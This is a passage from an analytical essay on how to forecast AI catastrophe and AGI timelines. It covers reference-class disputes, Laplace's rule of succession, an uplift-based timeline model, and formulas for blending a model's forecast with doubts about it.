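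Those numbers are so large partly because the two people forecast different events, and only one event in a hundred is rare enough to matter. If both forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, a rough calculation suggests that about a thousand events would be enough with either score. Conflict forecasters can run this test because a system that covers every country every month soon produces thousands of low-probability forecasts. AI forecasters cannot collect a thousand events comparable to an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about AI, but more because there are too few cases than because of the scoring rules.

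Defenders of explicit probabilities reply that governments have to judge the risk whether or not they state a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that doing nothing is also a choice, and that rough, contested probabilities are often all that anyone has. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Vague words such as "negligible" also imply probabilities, but nobody can score them for accuracy.

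Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. Another reader of their essay objected that if the future is so uncertain, they cannot be confident of this either. The objection seems right, but it does not make the published probabilities any more accurate, and scoring helps only with questions that will have answers.

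The case for many policies does not depend on the exact level of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that would help across a wide range of risk estimates. *AI as Normal Technology*, their longer 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists some, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In Asterisk, the *AI 2027* group joined them in supporting transparency, independent audits and more technical expertise in government.

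Other policies do require a judgment about how likely the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that releasing powerful models openly would promote competition and help defenders if AI remains controllable, but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously for now. That advice makes sense only if loss of control is unlikely enough, so it also depends on an estimate of probability.

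### The dispute over reference classes

The base rate for AI catastrophe depends on which past events a forecaster compares it to, as the blogger Scott Alexander shows in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture began has killed everyone, which suggests a rate near 0%. But a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, and Alexander counts the earlier species as wiped out each time, which suggests a rate near 100%. Arguments over which comparison to use are known as "reference class tennis".

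Both lists are poor evidence. If every major invention had carried a 3% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 5% chance of surviving a hundred of them, and if one had caused extinction, nobody would be alive to count it. The list of species is short, and some earlier species may have evolved into the later ones rather than being killed by them. A reference class works best when the new case resembles the old ones about as closely as they resemble each other. Next year's civil wars usually resemble past ones that closely, but advanced AI probably doesn't resemble the cases on either list that closely.

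Using data about AI itself does not remove the difficulty. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend fitted to past deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction. But that trend would describe present systems, not the future ones people are worried about.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect. They quote Tetlock's example of Greece leaving the euro, which would have been unprecedented in 2015 but could still count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. They consider human extinction caused by AI far more unusual. The Industrial Revolution and past animal extinctions, for example, are no guide to whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it.

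Reference classes are more useful for dates. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used past technological developments to estimate an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% under other plausible assumptions. Davidson found severe problems with a simpler method, Laplace's rule of succession. After n years without success, this rule gives the chance of a first success within the next m years as

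m / (n + m + 1)

The estimated chance of AGI depends heavily on when the count of years without it begins. Counting from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, gives 64 years without AGI by 2020 and a 20% chance of AGI in the next 16 years. Counting from the 2012 advances in deep learning gives a 64% chance over the same 16 years.

### Trend models and new conditions

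People who forecast AI with causal or trend models argue that base rates mislead when conditions are new. If AI begins to improve itself, they say, the slow spread of electricity or the internet will be a poor guide to what happens next. The AI Futures Project calls its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic".

The project's 2026 update includes a simple model of this kind. It measures "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. If u is the present uplift, U is the level at which coding counts as fully automated, and d is the doubling time, then

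time remaining = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. At those figures, reaching the target would take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the present uplift were only 1.2, the highest figure in the range from a METR study, it would take 33 months. If the present uplift were 2 but the doubling time were ten months, it would take 42 months. A large error about today's uplift delays the forecast date by a year, while the delay from an error about the trend grows the longer the error lasts.

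Kokotajlo's three methods, based on uplift, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete, gave nearly the same date, which he found striking. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would provide, because he chose the inputs for all three and they all use the same underlying model of AI progress. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views.

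The group has also compared *AI 2027* with events, and estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The political predictions did worse. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, but the group thinks this has not happened. Conflict forecasters similarly found infant mortality far easier to predict than uprisings.

### Combining a forecast with doubts about it

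Brendan, another of the update's authors, lowered the model's probability of fully automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, to allow for things it might have left out. A simple formula can make such adjustments explicit. Let q be the chance that the forecaster's model applies, f its forecast, and b the fallback rate, which is the probability of the event if the model does not apply. Then

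blended estimate = q × f + (1 − q) × b

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this formula to catastrophes that scientists consider extremely unlikely. Suppose a report estimates the risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

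For AI, the numbers below are purely illustrative. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability of catastrophe and the fallback rate is 1%. If there is a 50% chance that the model applies, the blended estimate is 5.5%. If the chance is only 20%, the estimate is 2.8%. Doubting the model lowers the estimate in this case, but only because the fallback rate is lower than the forecast:

| Fallback rate (b) | Estimate if q = 0.5 | Estimate if q = 0.2 |
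|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% | 26% |

With a fallback rate of 30%, lower confidence in the model raises the estimate. It also makes the estimate depend more on the disputed reference class. When q is 0.2, changing the fallback rate by ten percentage points moves the estimate by eight points, while the same change in the model's forecast moves it by two.

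Low confidence in a forecast is therefore no evidence that the risk is low. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the argument that AI will be fine because nobody knows what it will do. He compares this to seeing a huge alien starship approach Earth and concluding that there is nothing to worry about because we have no base rate. But his own rule of giving 50% to any statement we are totally uncertain about is no better founded. It divides the future into two scenarios and gives each 50%, which has the same fault as dividing it into a hundred and giving each 1%, a method he rightly rejects.

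Doubt about a model has the largest proportional effect on very low forecasts. If a sceptic's model yields a probability of 0.4%, but has a 90% chance of being right and the fallback rate if it is wrong is 5%, the blended estimate is 0.86%, more than twice the original. The same doubt would lower a forecast of 10% only to 9.5%. Sceptics who give very low probabilities therefore need strong reasons to trust their models, or to think the fallback rate is very low too.

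Lohn proposes that forecasters avoid choosing a fallback rate by reporting two numbers. Belief is the strength of the evidence that the event will happen, and Plausibility is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it will not. In the example with q at 0.2, the model gets 20% of the weight. One-tenth of that (2%) supports catastrophe and nine-tenths (18%) counts against it, so Belief is 2% and Plausibility is 82%. The 80-point gap between them represents ignorance.

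A single probability can hide this gap. In another of Lohn's examples, two experts could both give a 25% chance of catastrophe. One has firm evidence on both sides and a Plausibility of 25%, while the other has almost no evidence and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Research could change the second expert's estimate far more than the first's. However, a range from 2% to 82% is little help to a government that has to act, which still needs an estimate of the fallback rate.

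### What each kind of AI forecast can support

Forecasts of direction are most dependable for measured capabilities over the next few years. Companies and governments can reasonably plan for AI that handles longer and harder tasks, and correct those plans as results come in. Forecasts about the direction of wages, political stability or safety are much weaker, because those outcomes depend on how people respond.

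Rankings worked well for countries because researchers could compare them with many outbreaks of conflict. A ranking of threats to humanity can't be tested this way, but it can still be useful if the gaps are large enough. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact. Even the sceptics' 0.1% for an AI catastrophe is more than 10,000 times the asteroid risk over the rest of this century, so AI would remain the greater concern if the 0.1% were a hundred times too high. Comparisons with nuclear war or pandemics are less secure, because a 250-fold disagreement about AI could easily reverse the order.

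Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are useful as ranges of dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel made forecasts that imply an overall probability of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A government could use these figures to prepare for an early arrival without counting on one, but they would be a poor basis for a policy that works only if AGI arrives in a particular decade.

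Estimates of the probability of catastrophe can support the fewest decisions. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny, so acting on them doesn't commit us to a rule that would prohibit almost everything. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that those probabilities have no sound basis. One way to use them despite this dispute is to ask how high the risk must be for a policy to be worthwhile. If a policy is worthwhile at any risk above 0.05%, both the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% support it. If it is worthwhile only above 5%, the two groups will disagree, and no forecasting record yet shows which is closer to the truth.
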